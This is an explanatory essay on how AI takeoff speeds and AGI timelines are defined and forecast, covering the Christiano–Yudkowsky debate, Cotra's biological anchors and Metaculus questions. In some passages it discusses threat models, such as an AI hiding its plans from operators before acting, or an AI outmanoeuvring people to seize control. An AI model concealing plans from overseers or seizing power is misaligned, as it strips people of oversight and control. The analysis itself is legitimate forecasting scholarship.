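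Davidson turned the comparison into a scale by dividing each doubling time by the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2 and then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He counts a ratio of 4 or more as fast and a ratio of 2 or less as slow. The four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and about 3, and every ratio since 1913 has been below 2. His best guess for AI was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2, but he put the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%.

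Christiano was also less committed to a slow takeoff than his reputation suggests. In 2018 he put the probability of a fast one at about 30%. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of his later argument with Yudkowsky, describes him as holding "the gradualist torch" but says he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. He later raised his estimate to between 40% and 50%, but placed nearly all of the probability on futures close to the boundary he had drawn.

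### Barnett's list

By 2020 the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett found discussions of takeoff "very confusing". When he asked people what they meant by a slow or fast takeoff, they often described something quite different from what he had supposed. He compiled the definitions he knew, and the main ones were these:

| Name | What decides the matter |
|---|---|
| FOOM, or hard takeoff | Whether a single AI outgrows the rest of the world's ability to control it |
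| Hanson's "slow" takeoff | Whether progress stays fairly even across projects |
| Bostrom's three takeoffs | Clock time from human-level AI to strong superintelligence |
| Continuous takeoff | Whether progress is in line with past trends |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | Whether output doubles in four years before it doubles in one |
| No takeoff | Whether growth stays below some very high level, perhaps 30% a year |
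| Drexler's takeoff | Whether AI comes as many separate services that help to improve one another |
| Baumann's soft takeoff | How quickly autonomous AI's share of the economy rises |

Barnett added several less common ones, including a "semihard" takeoff about which he could say only that it lay somewhere between soft and hard.

Barnett rightly puts "slow" in quotation marks when describing Hanson's position. Hanson denied that one project would outgrow all the others, but he thought the economy might double every month. Calling his position slow recast a disagreement about whether growth would be concentrated in one project as a disagreement about speed.

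Barnett took the term "continuous takeoff" from the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, but wrote his own definition, which separates discontinuity from speed better than the other definitions do. Some readers preferred "gradual", since a curve can be continuous in the mathematical sense and still rise almost vertically. Barnett saw another difficulty. Whether a change counts as discontinuous depends on which trend one extends. Someone in 1800 who projected the previous century's growth forward would have badly underestimated the next century's, so the Industrial Revolution might count as a discontinuity. But it might not have surprised someone who expected growth itself to keep speeding up.

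Others objected to measuring takeoff in calendar time at all. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring it by how much useful AI safety work people can do between human-level AI and superintelligence. If AI tools made every computer scientist 100 times as effective, they would do as much work in a month as they now do in eight years, and a takeoff of a few days might leave people fully in control. This measure is closer to what people worried about safety want to know, but it is much harder to apply because nobody can say in advance which safety work will prove useful.

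### Two invented futures

To see the effect of these definitions, suppose human-level AI arrives in January 2028 and strong superintelligence in January 2030. Suppose also that world output grows by 3% a year in 2026 and 2027, 4% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and then doubles in 2030.

People could agree about every event in this scenario and still appear to disagree, because they define the terms differently. Bostrom would call the takeoff moderate because it lasts two years. Christiano would call it fast because output rises by only 21% over the four years before it doubles. It would be soft by Vinge's durations, and it would not be FOOM if several firms stayed level with one another throughout.

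In another future, output grows by 12%, 18%, 25% and 30% in successive years and then doubles in the fifth. It rises by 115% over the first four years, so the takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's main test. Yet growth in even the first year is more than twice the average for the fifteen years to 1977, and the modern world economy has never sustained anything like the growth of the later years.

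The same figures aren't enough to classify the takeoff by Bostrom's definition, because they don't include the dates on which the AI arrived. If an AI reached human level on the last day of the fourth year and became superintelligent within a week, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition and fast by Bostrom's.

This future also creates a problem within Christiano's own definition. Output first doubles within two calendar years in years four and five. If growth had been 3% a year before this future began, output would have risen by only about 92% over the eight years before those two, so the eight-year doubling just fails to arrive in time. On Davidson's scale, the successive doublings take about 22 years, 3.4 years and one year, giving ratios of 6.4 and 3.4, and the larger ratio counts as fast. The abrupt change comes at the beginning, when growth goes from 3% to 12%, so a test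 that covers only the last doubling and the four years before it will miss it.

### Yudkowsky's answer

In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's post in an online chat and then argued with him directly. He called it disingenuous to say that a slow takeoff has a larger impact sooner, because people who expected a slow takeoff usually expected AI's large effects to arrive at a later date than he did. The effects come sooner under a slow takeoff only if both sides assume the same date for superintelligence, and they disagreed about that date.

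Yudkowsky also thought Christiano had misdescribed fast takeoff. Christiano had written that in a fast takeoff, growth might go from 3% to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% until an AI killed everyone. He was happy to argue that output would not double over four years before it doubled in one, if the AI converting the solar system into something else counted as the one-year doubling.

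He objected mostly to Christiano's second premise. He accepted that a powerful AI would have slightly worse predecessors but denied that they would have almost as much effect. He returned to the threshold he had described in 2008. A nuclear reactor dies down if each fission causes an average of 0.999 further fissions, but one of nearly the same design runs away if the average is 1.001. Similarly, he argued, an AI that could hide 95% of its plans from its operators would have reason to wait, whereas one that could hide all of them might act. He also gave the example of chimpanzees, which have most of the brain machinery that humans have but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

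Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or build an economy, so that ability could appear suddenly as a side effect. AI companies do select for usefulness, he argued, and a quantity that people are trying hard to increase usually rises in smaller steps. Yudkowsky thought this explained away the human example without explaining why AI should behave differently. He took humans as evidence that a fairly small change in design can produce a great many abilities at once, and he saw no reason why AI developers could not come across a change like that.

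Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed less about self-improvement than the labels suggest. Christiano expected AI to make research twice as fast, then twice as fast again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. Yudkowsky had described the same kind of shrinking series in 1998. Christiano's slow takeoff includes an intelligence explosion and is fast by most people's standards, but he rejected the claim that the explosion would come without a slower acceleration first. If some system could "foom" in a day, he argued, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and would have done it first.

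That reply works if many well-funded groups are trying every promising approach. Yudkowsky doubted that they would be. He pointed out that important inventions often come from a poorly funded part of a large field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did, and thought AlphaGo was a recent example. Christiano replied that Go programs had improved suddenly because a large laboratory entered a field previously led by individual programmers. He expected investment to be in the trillions of dollars by the time AI was close to transforming the world, which would leave few neglected areas where this could happen. People can check this part of the disagreement over time by looking at how crowded the field becomes.

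Another reason Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to show up in economic output was that he thought regulation already limited growth more than a lack of cleverness did. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day and then wait years for permission to sell it, and many places forbid new houses no matter how cheaply a robot could build them. Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build factories, solar panels and data centres.

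Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding something to bet on. Christiano suggested that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that this would look like Christiano's forecast coming true, provided AI had clearly caused it, but he could not name an equally good early sign for his own forecast. As Christiano put it, "you don't get to win until doom". This doesn't make Yudkowsky's position false, but it is a weakness in the position as a forecast, because until the very end it predicts the same ordinary growth as a theory that growth will always be ordinary.

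### Does output measure the right thing?

Kokotajlo, who shared many of Yudkowsky's worries, argued in a post that GDP is a poor measure of takeoff. He said the event that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Growth and the point of no return are both effects of better AI, but nobody had shown that they would come at about the same time.

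He gave several ways the point of no return could come first. The skills needed to win a political or military struggle might be easier to develop than those needed to run an economy. A very capable AI might at first be too expensive to replace ordinary workers but still be used to advise a government. Governments might keep their best systems secret. Conquest could also be faster than economic growth, since new products need factories that take years to build, while Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years.

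Kokotajlo also described two scenarios in which Christiano's test gives the wrong answer. In one, a human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It quickly outmanoeuvres its opponents but is too expensive to change the economy much, so output grows gradually and the takeoff counts as slow. In the other, weaker AI systems make large profits and alarm everybody for years, but they spread around the world so slowly that growth hardly changes. Growth then jumps from 3% to 300% a year, so the takeoff counts as fast even though people had plenty of warning.

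Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output did not accelerate strongly until about 1850. One reader replied that growth was already unusually fast by 1700. Britain's population had grown by about 0.39% a year since 1500, nearly three times the rate of the previous five centuries, which was already high by historical standards. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought, but he kept his general argument. Christiano did not accept that argument and still expected growth to speed up first, partly because he thought developers could turn AI into products much faster than they had earlier technologies.

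Kokotajlo's forecast changed with the choice of measure. In one discussion, he put the chance of a hard takeoff at 70% in the intuitive sense of the word, but said the chance of a fast takeoff was more like 85% by Christiano's test.

Even without a catastrophe or secrecy, AI can improve steadily while output jumps. Suppose AI and human workers are perfect substitutes, so that total output is simply what each produces. Set human output at 1 and let AI output triple every year:

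| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

The AI output in this table triples every year. For a long time it is too small a part of the economy to matter, and then it quickly becomes most of it. Christiano used this example to defend his definition, because total output almost doubles in the four years before it first doubles in one, and a little growth in human output makes up the difference. But the margin is narrow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the economy first doubles in a year that begins with AI producing only half as much as people do. Over the four years before that, with human output growing 3% a year, total output rises by only about two-thirds. By Christiano's definition, the takeoff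 is then fast, even though AI progress is just as smooth.

Christiano thought the real economy would support his forecast more than the table did, because people and AI working together would produce more than the sum of their separate outputs, so the economic benefits would come earlier. A critic replied that the tasks AI could not do would limit everything else until AI could do them all, so most of the benefit would come at the end.

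Measured output can also hide how good the AI is. If half of what people buy becomes ten times cheaper, a basket of goods that used to cost $100 costs $55. If that half becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs about $50, so an enormous difference in technology changes the statistic only slightly. Similarly, in Davidson's growth model, an unlimited supply of artificial thinking raises output only about fourfold if machines, buildings and technology are held fixed.

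For these reasons the *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes a takeoff in AI's capabilities from a takeoff in its impact. The main measure of capability is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with tasks weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. One measure of impact is the time it takes economic growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year. Either takeoff could be faster. Regulation might slow the impact by spreading AI's effects over decades, or make it sudden by holding them back almost completely until an AI forced its way past the rules. Davidson thought impact was probably more important but harder to predict. His measure of capability avoids many of the problems with GDP, but economists publish GDP figures regularly, and nobody can look up the share of tasks that AI could readily automate.

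Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. People had called forecasts like this slow, but Davidson thought the name was wrong. The article compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

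### "Smooth" and "sharp"

In 2024 Raemon, a LessWrong writer, argued that people should stop using "slow takeoff" in Christiano's sense. He had long assumed the term meant a takeoff that took longer, and he thought policymakers new to the subject would assume the same or think it meant powerful AI was a long way off. He complained that after seven years people were still using "slow" to mean "maybe faster than 'fast'".

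He meant this almost literally. Suppose superintelligence is ten years of ordinary research away. If AI doesn't help with the research until the very end, superintelligence arrives in ten years. If AI doubles the speed of research after four years, and doubles it again two years later, superintelligence arrives in six and a half. People call this second, more gradual path slow, even though it reaches superintelligence sooner. Davidson similarly argues that if the requirements for building AGI stay fixed, a faster takeoff means AGI comes later, because the earlier systems did less to help. Yudkowsky's objection still applies, since people who disagree about takeoff usually disagree about the requirements too.

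Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead. He was also willing to go back to "soft" and "hard", which had a longer history. "Continuous" and "discontinuous" would also have worked, but he didn't expect people to keep using words with so many syllables.

Some readers objected that "smooth" leaves out what they cared about, the time between the first AI able to do transformative work and AI far better than people at almost everything. Developers could cross that gap smoothly in a few weeks. Others thought that "smooth" and "soft" were as reassuring as "slow" and would mislead the public in the same way. One reader suspected that people had recommended Christiano's view as the sensible alternative to FOOM partly because it sounded reassuring, without noticing that an Industrial Revolution a hundred times faster would last about a year and a half. Several wanted to drop paired terms and instead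 state a beginning, an end and the number of years between them.

Stating numbers is the best of these suggestions for forecasters, because it would have prevented most of the confusion in the two invented futures. It is less practical in conversation, where people will still need adjectives. "Smooth" and "sharp" describe discontinuity better, as long as nobody uses them for speed. Raemon's claim about policymakers was a prediction, and he said he would bet money on it having real consequences. A reader offered to bet that no American president would use the phrase "slow takeoff" in a speech about AI.

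"Soft" and "hard" would bring back an older problem, since they have stood for nearly every distinction on Barnett's list. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes the 2021 argument as one between Christiano's "soft takeoff" and Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff", although Vinge's soft takeoff had nothing to do with world output. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one. One reader of that essay wanted to drop "slow" and keep "continuous". Another replied that both words were needed, because a takeoff's duration and its smoothness are different things.

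## What does "timelines" refer to, and timelines to what?

AI timelines are forecasts of when a milestone such as human-level AI will be reached, and they are separate from the speed of takeoff. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2070 and superintelligence a week later, or human-level AI next year and superintelligence in 2070. In ordinary English, however, a timeline is a series of dated events or a project schedule, which usually has somebody in charge of it.

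### From a schedule to a belief

The earliest use of "AI timeline" found so far is in *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which refers to "AI timeline predictions" and explains that these are dates by which we should expect someone to have created AI. Armstrong and Sotala may have explained the phrase because the paper was for a conference, where readers might not know it. The paper also uses "timeline" in its ordinary sense, for the "timeline of previous revolutions" behind Hanson's growth model. Sotala worked at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, and LessWrong's members had already discussed some of the results, according to the forum's announcement of the paper. Older forum uses therefore probably exist, but none has turned up.

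That paper still uses "timeline" for part of a prediction, but within ten years people were speaking of timelines as something a person has. In November 2020 somebody asked in the title of an Effective Altruism Forum post whether a certain scheme was a good way to bet on "short timelines", and by 2022 a researcher had published an update on "my personal AI timelines". People now describe their own views by saying "my timelines are short", much as they might describe their politics as liberal.

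### How Armstrong and Sotala scored old predictions

Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, reduced each of the 95 to a single year for human-level AI:

- If the predictor gave a range, he took the middle of it.
- If the predictor named a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
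- If the prediction summarised several experts, he took the median expert.
- If the predictor gave a date only for superintelligence, or only for something short of human-level AI, he used that date unchanged.

The last rule mixes different events. Armstrong defended it by arguing that the list had few such cases, split about evenly between the two kinds.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gave a standard deviation of 26 years even after excluding every date beyond 2100. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about forecasters. They found little support for the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be used to test it fell within five years of the predictor's expected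 death. They found more support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away, since 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead.

The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a warning about the rest. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date fairly soon after it was made.

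Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this result came from a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The public data had no column for expertise, but it had one for how each predictor had arrived at a date. In that column, 62 entries were marked "expert authority", the same as the number of experts in the paper. The label covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who used a model or an argument went into the other group. Good, Ray Kurzweil and three others were in both groups.

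Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Predictors | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ a great deal, although the data are sparse. The table doesn't show that AGI researchers know more, since people are more likely to enter a field if they already think it will succeed soon.

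The mistake doesn't affect the reasons Armstrong and Sotala gave for expecting experts to do badly. Experts are good at repeated tasks with quick feedback, but nobody gets feedback on predictions of when a machine that has never existed will be built. They also distinguished "grind", which is a known kind of work whose length people can estimate fairly well, from "insight", such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians rarely try to date. A forecast based on the growth of computing power assumes that AI needs only grind, and many forecasters had never argued for that assumption.

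### Cotra's biological anchors

The most influential forecast based on computing power came in September 2020, when Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* on LessWrong. She forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined that impact more precisely as the economy growing ten times faster, at about 32% a year, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

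Her method, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises, has four steps:

1. Use biology to guess how much computation it would take to train such an AI. One of these "anchors" starts from the human brain, and another from all the computation that animals' brains performed over the course of evolution.
2. Weight the guesses by how plausible they are, and keep back 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low.
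3. Estimate how quickly usable computation will grow as budgets rise, chips get cheaper and better algorithms get more out of each chip.
4. Work out when the supply will meet the requirement.

This gave a chance of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

Anyone who disagreed could change an input and see how the date moved. One reviewer on LessWrong called the report "the best thing that's ever been written about AI timelines" and compared it to a climate model. The reviewer wanted everyone to start from Cotra's model and adjust it, rather than average her date with dates from other methods. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* called the method the best available, though the blog's author helped run Open Philanthropy.

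Cotra shortened her forecast for transformative AI in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Readers noticed that the chance per year drops from nearly 4% just before 2040 to 1% just after. Cotra replied that spending on AI could not keep rising at its current rate, so progress would slow if the boom had not produced transformative AI by then.

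Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes the late date mostly to one input. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. She based this figure mainly on a study of image recognition and said she had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. A later estimate was 200%. Because of this and smaller errors, she had expected usable computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it had grown 10.7-fold.

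A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If AI needs 10ⁿ times as much usable computation as people have now, and the supply grows by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

n / log₁₀ g

If n is 12, roughly the distance that Astral Codex Ten describes, the wait is about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 13 years. The full model gives different dates because it spreads its probability over several anchors. When John Crox put the newer figures into a later version by Tom Davidson, it gave 2030.

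Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra's date for transformative AI was about twenty years too late. That may turn out to be right, but transformative AI has not arrived, so the conclusion rests on comparing her forecast with newer ones. The measured growth of computation is better evidence. It shows that one of her inputs was badly wrong, though it can't show whether her anchors were right.

### Which event?

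Cotra changed her timelines in 2022 partly because she came to think AI would have to do less. She had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of machine learning research would be enough. If the field were ten years from building an AI scientist, AI systems that made its research ten times faster would cut that to one year. She was still forecasting when AI would transform the world, but she now thought a system that was easier to build could start that change.

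The same LessWrong reviewer wanted to use her model to forecast the point of no return instead of the arrival of transformative AI. Anyone who quoted a date from that discussion without saying which event it referred to could be wrong by years.

More recent forecasters have defined narrower endpoints. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses one called the automated coder. An AI company has reached it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for reaching this point from late 2029 to mid-2028.

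A company can meet this condition and still depend heavily on its engineers. Suppose the engineers could produce 10 units of software a month without AI, the AI could produce 11 without them, and together they produce 40. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has an automated coder. But laying them off would cut its output by almost three-quarters.

The same forecaster's "timeline" can differ by a year or two depending on the endpoint. In February 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland gave their medians in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding in 2029 and superintelligence about a year later. Lifland expected full automation of coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence two years after that. Kokotajlo's "timeline" was therefore 2029 or roughly 2030, and Lifland's might have been 2032 or 2034.

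### Which number?

A forecast that spreads probability over many years has no single date in it. Suppose that a forecaster gives these chances:

| Year | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 17% | 27% |
| 2028 | 13% | 40% |
| 2029 | 11% | 51% |
| 2030 | 8% | 59% |
| Later or never | 41% | |

The forecast gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2026. The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, and the median is 2029. Someone could truthfully give any of these dates when asked "What are your timelines?" The most likely year tends to come before the median in forecasts like this one, because AI can't arrive earlier than now but could arrive very late.

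Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors ran into this problem with *AI 2027*, a scenario they published in April 2025. It describes an invented company whose AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating every human at every task during 2027. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through. A story has to put its events in some year, and they used the year they thought most likely, although their median forecasts were later.

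The text does not make clear what its median refers to. It calls the events of 2027 "roughly our median guess" and adds that they might happen up to five times faster or slower. This seems to be about how long the rise in AI capabilities takes, so that one year might really be ten weeks or five years. A hurried reader would take it as a median for the date.

Newspapers made the mistake when the group released a new model. In January 2026, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that several newspapers had compared the group's old most likely year with its new medians. Some newspapers had also credited Kokotajlo with a date that came from Lifland's settings. The piece admitted that the group had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. In the table above, a journalist who reported 2027 one year and 2029 the next would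 announce a two-year delay, although the forecaster's numbers had not changed.

The AI Futures Project complained about headlines including the Guardian's "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". "Delays" fits the older meaning of "timeline", a schedule that someone can move back, but the expert had only changed his forecast.

Specialists do this too. A forum post about Cotra's update was titled *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (TAI means transformative AI). A reader asked its author to add "median" to the title, so that nobody would think "we're ok until 2040". Cotra's forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by about 2026.

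Even a median for a stated endpoint can be unstable. A reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave a median of early 2031 for the full automation of AI research and development, with a 25% chance by mid-2028. After thinking more carefully, the reader withdrew part of the comment because the views behind it were not stable. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast by more than a year between December 2025 and April 2026, and slightly further in the same direction in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Revising a forecast as evidence comes in is sensible, but a "timeline" quoted without its date may already be outdated.

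### On what condition?

Cotra's 2020 model left out events that might stop the normal progress of AI research. A reader of her update thought this could be the largest omission. Chip factories cost billions and are easy for governments to control, and in 2020 governments had shown they would act quickly when frightened. If regulation delayed AI by twenty years, every forecast that assumed no regulation would look bad. The reader accepted that competition between countries might prevent such a delay, but doubted that it necessarily would.

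Suppose that someone gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2035 if nobody deliberately slows it down. Suppose the same person sees a 40% chance that governments will impose a long delay, which would leave almost no chance by 2035. The overall chance is then

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%

Both 50% and 30% are this person's timelines, and the median for the unconditional forecast falls after 2035.

Estimates of how soon people could build AGI if they spared no expense are earlier than estimates that assume progress as usual or account for politics. Without contradicting themselves, a forecaster might say 2030 for an all-out effort, 2035 for progress as usual, and 2040 after accounting for politics. If the forecaster says only "2030", listeners may think it is a prediction of when AGI will arrive, rather than a claim about what engineers could achieve. Cotra distinguished her model's output from her "all-things-considered"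 view, though in 2020 the two were close.

If the date depends on what people decide, they can also prefer an earlier or later one. OpenAI later said it preferred short timelines.

### Do the shortest timelines go with the mildest AGI?

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean something mild by the term. Ten years earlier, twenty years to AGI counted as a short timeline. Now even people who aren't worried about AI may say five, and she suspects that many of them combine a very short timeline to AGI with a very long one to AI that transforms the physical world.

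To show the difference, she asks people to suppose that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in 2028, and then to estimate how many years of progress in batteries, materials or spacecraft, at the old human pace, would happen in each calendar year. On a fast view, centuries of progress would soon take only months. On what specialists call a slow view, the world would still become unrecognisable within a few years. She thinks most sceptics expect AI to speed up research only modestly, or just to keep it from stagnating.

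A less demanding definition of AGI also makes takeoff look slower. If superintelligence arrives in 2034, someone who called a 2027 system AGI will count a takeoff of seven years, while someone who first used the term for a 2032 system will count two years for the same events.

The best-known short forecasts don't fit Cotra's pattern very well. *AI 2027* placed superintelligence, the most demanding endpoint, within three years of its publication. In February 2026 Kokotajlo still expected superintelligence only about a year after full automation of coding, so his timelines to both were short.

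Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is harder to classify. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, criticizes the prediction as imprecise, gives it a strict definition, and puts the chance that it would come true at about 6%. If Anthropic meant something like the strict version, its forecast is another exception. If it meant something milder, the forecast supports Cotra, and the 6% estimate is for a different prediction.

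Cotra's own revision fits better, since her date moved earlier partly because she lowered the bar for the first AI that would matter. But within one person's forecasts, this pattern is almost a matter of logic, because a step toward a milestone can't come after it. Her claim is about differences between people, and famous forecasts are a poor sample for testing it, because a forecast of superintelligence in two years gets far more attention than a forecast of a better office assistant. A fair test would need many forecasters to answer the same written question. Platforms such as Metaculus and surveys of AI researchers are meant to provide this.

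## How do forecasting platforms and expert surveys turn these terms into questions?

Two questions about AGI have each drawn at least about 1,800 forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people predict events and earn points for accuracy. Both questions include written conditions for what would count, which people who talk about "my timelines" usually leave out. The resulting dates are precise, but they are forecasts of when somebody will meet those conditions, some of which are odd.

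### Two tests for AGI

The older question opened in January 2020. An earlier title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called the event AGI. The site now calls it *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). A single system has to be able to do four things:

- Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by talking to it, of the type that would win a silver medal in a contest called the Loebner Prize.
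- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to.
- Match a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the usual controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

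The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. This rules out simply packaging four specialised programs together. The question's author thought a typical college-educated person could easily do all of these tasks.

The second question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened in August 2020 and sets a harder test. A copy of it on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gives the conditions. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who know how to spot a machine. It must score at least 75% on every subject in a broad set of exam questions and 90% on average, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, given suitable robot hands and written instructions, so a system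 that could do every office job but couldn't build the car would not count.

The median forecasts have moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Over the first eleven months, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved sixteen months later. It then moved almost a year earlier in three months, while the date for general AI moved nearly two years earlier. The median for weakly general AI had once been earlier than any of these dates, at 18 October 2025, when a trader set up Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*

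In late October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus put a quarter of their probability for weakly general AI before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. This can make sense because the question resolves to the day somebody first described the successful system in public, even if the ruling comes much later. Some forecasters may think such a system already exists, while others may not have updated their forecasts.

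Traders on Manifold's copy of the general AI question had an expected date of 2036. This date is a mean, so a few very late guesses could put it years after the median even if the two groups of forecasters agreed completely.

### How a question gets stuck

Suppose a company releases a system that can do most office work and was trained on much of the public Internet. Read strictly, the weakly general AI question excludes this system, however good it is at mathematics, because its training data contains far more than ten SAT exams. The company also has little commercial reason to test how quickly the system learns Montezuma's Revenge, a game from 1984. The question could therefore stay open for years after most people had concluded that AGI was here. At least one trader on Manifold bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of the "Montezuma's revenge" and "unified system" requirements.

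The same question could also resolve too easily, because no demonstration is needed if the developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system meets the conditions. If people dispute a case, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. That is a sensible way to handle technicalities, but it means forecasters are partly predicting the opinions of three people.

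Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, as "Ambiguous", which shows the risk of making a condition depend on an institution. The weakly general AI question avoids this outcome because it requires only a test of the type that would win the medal, though somebody still has to decide which tests are of that type.

Narrower questions have fewer such problems. The Metaculus question *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* was about a score on a set of abstract puzzles. It resolved on 20 December 2024, about eighteen months before the median date its four forecasters predicted. The question was easy to settle because it depended on a single benchmark score, but for that reason its result is little evidence about AGI.

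Manifold users have voted in monthly polls on whether weak AGI exists, with no definition of AGI or set conditions to meet, and by the summer of 2024 about a third thought it did. Such a poll can't be decided by a technicality in its conditions, but its result may change because people have started to use the term differently, even if no AI has improved.

Defining AGI doesn't guarantee agreement on whether it exists. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, while Metaculus's question on a weaker form of AGI was still unresolved.

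### How long from AGI to superintelligence?

In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asks about the gap between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. This is the nearest thing to a direct question about takeoff speed. The median was 42.2 months in November 2024, 32.6 in October 2025 and 28.1 in October 2026. The middle half of the latest forecast runs from about eight months to almost ten years. Bostrom would call the median a moderate takeoff.

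Forecasters thought the speeds that FOOM originally suggested were very unlikely. In November 2024, forecasters on casens's question gave about a 2% chance to a gap of less than one day (0.033 months) and nearly 11% to a gap of more than fifty years.

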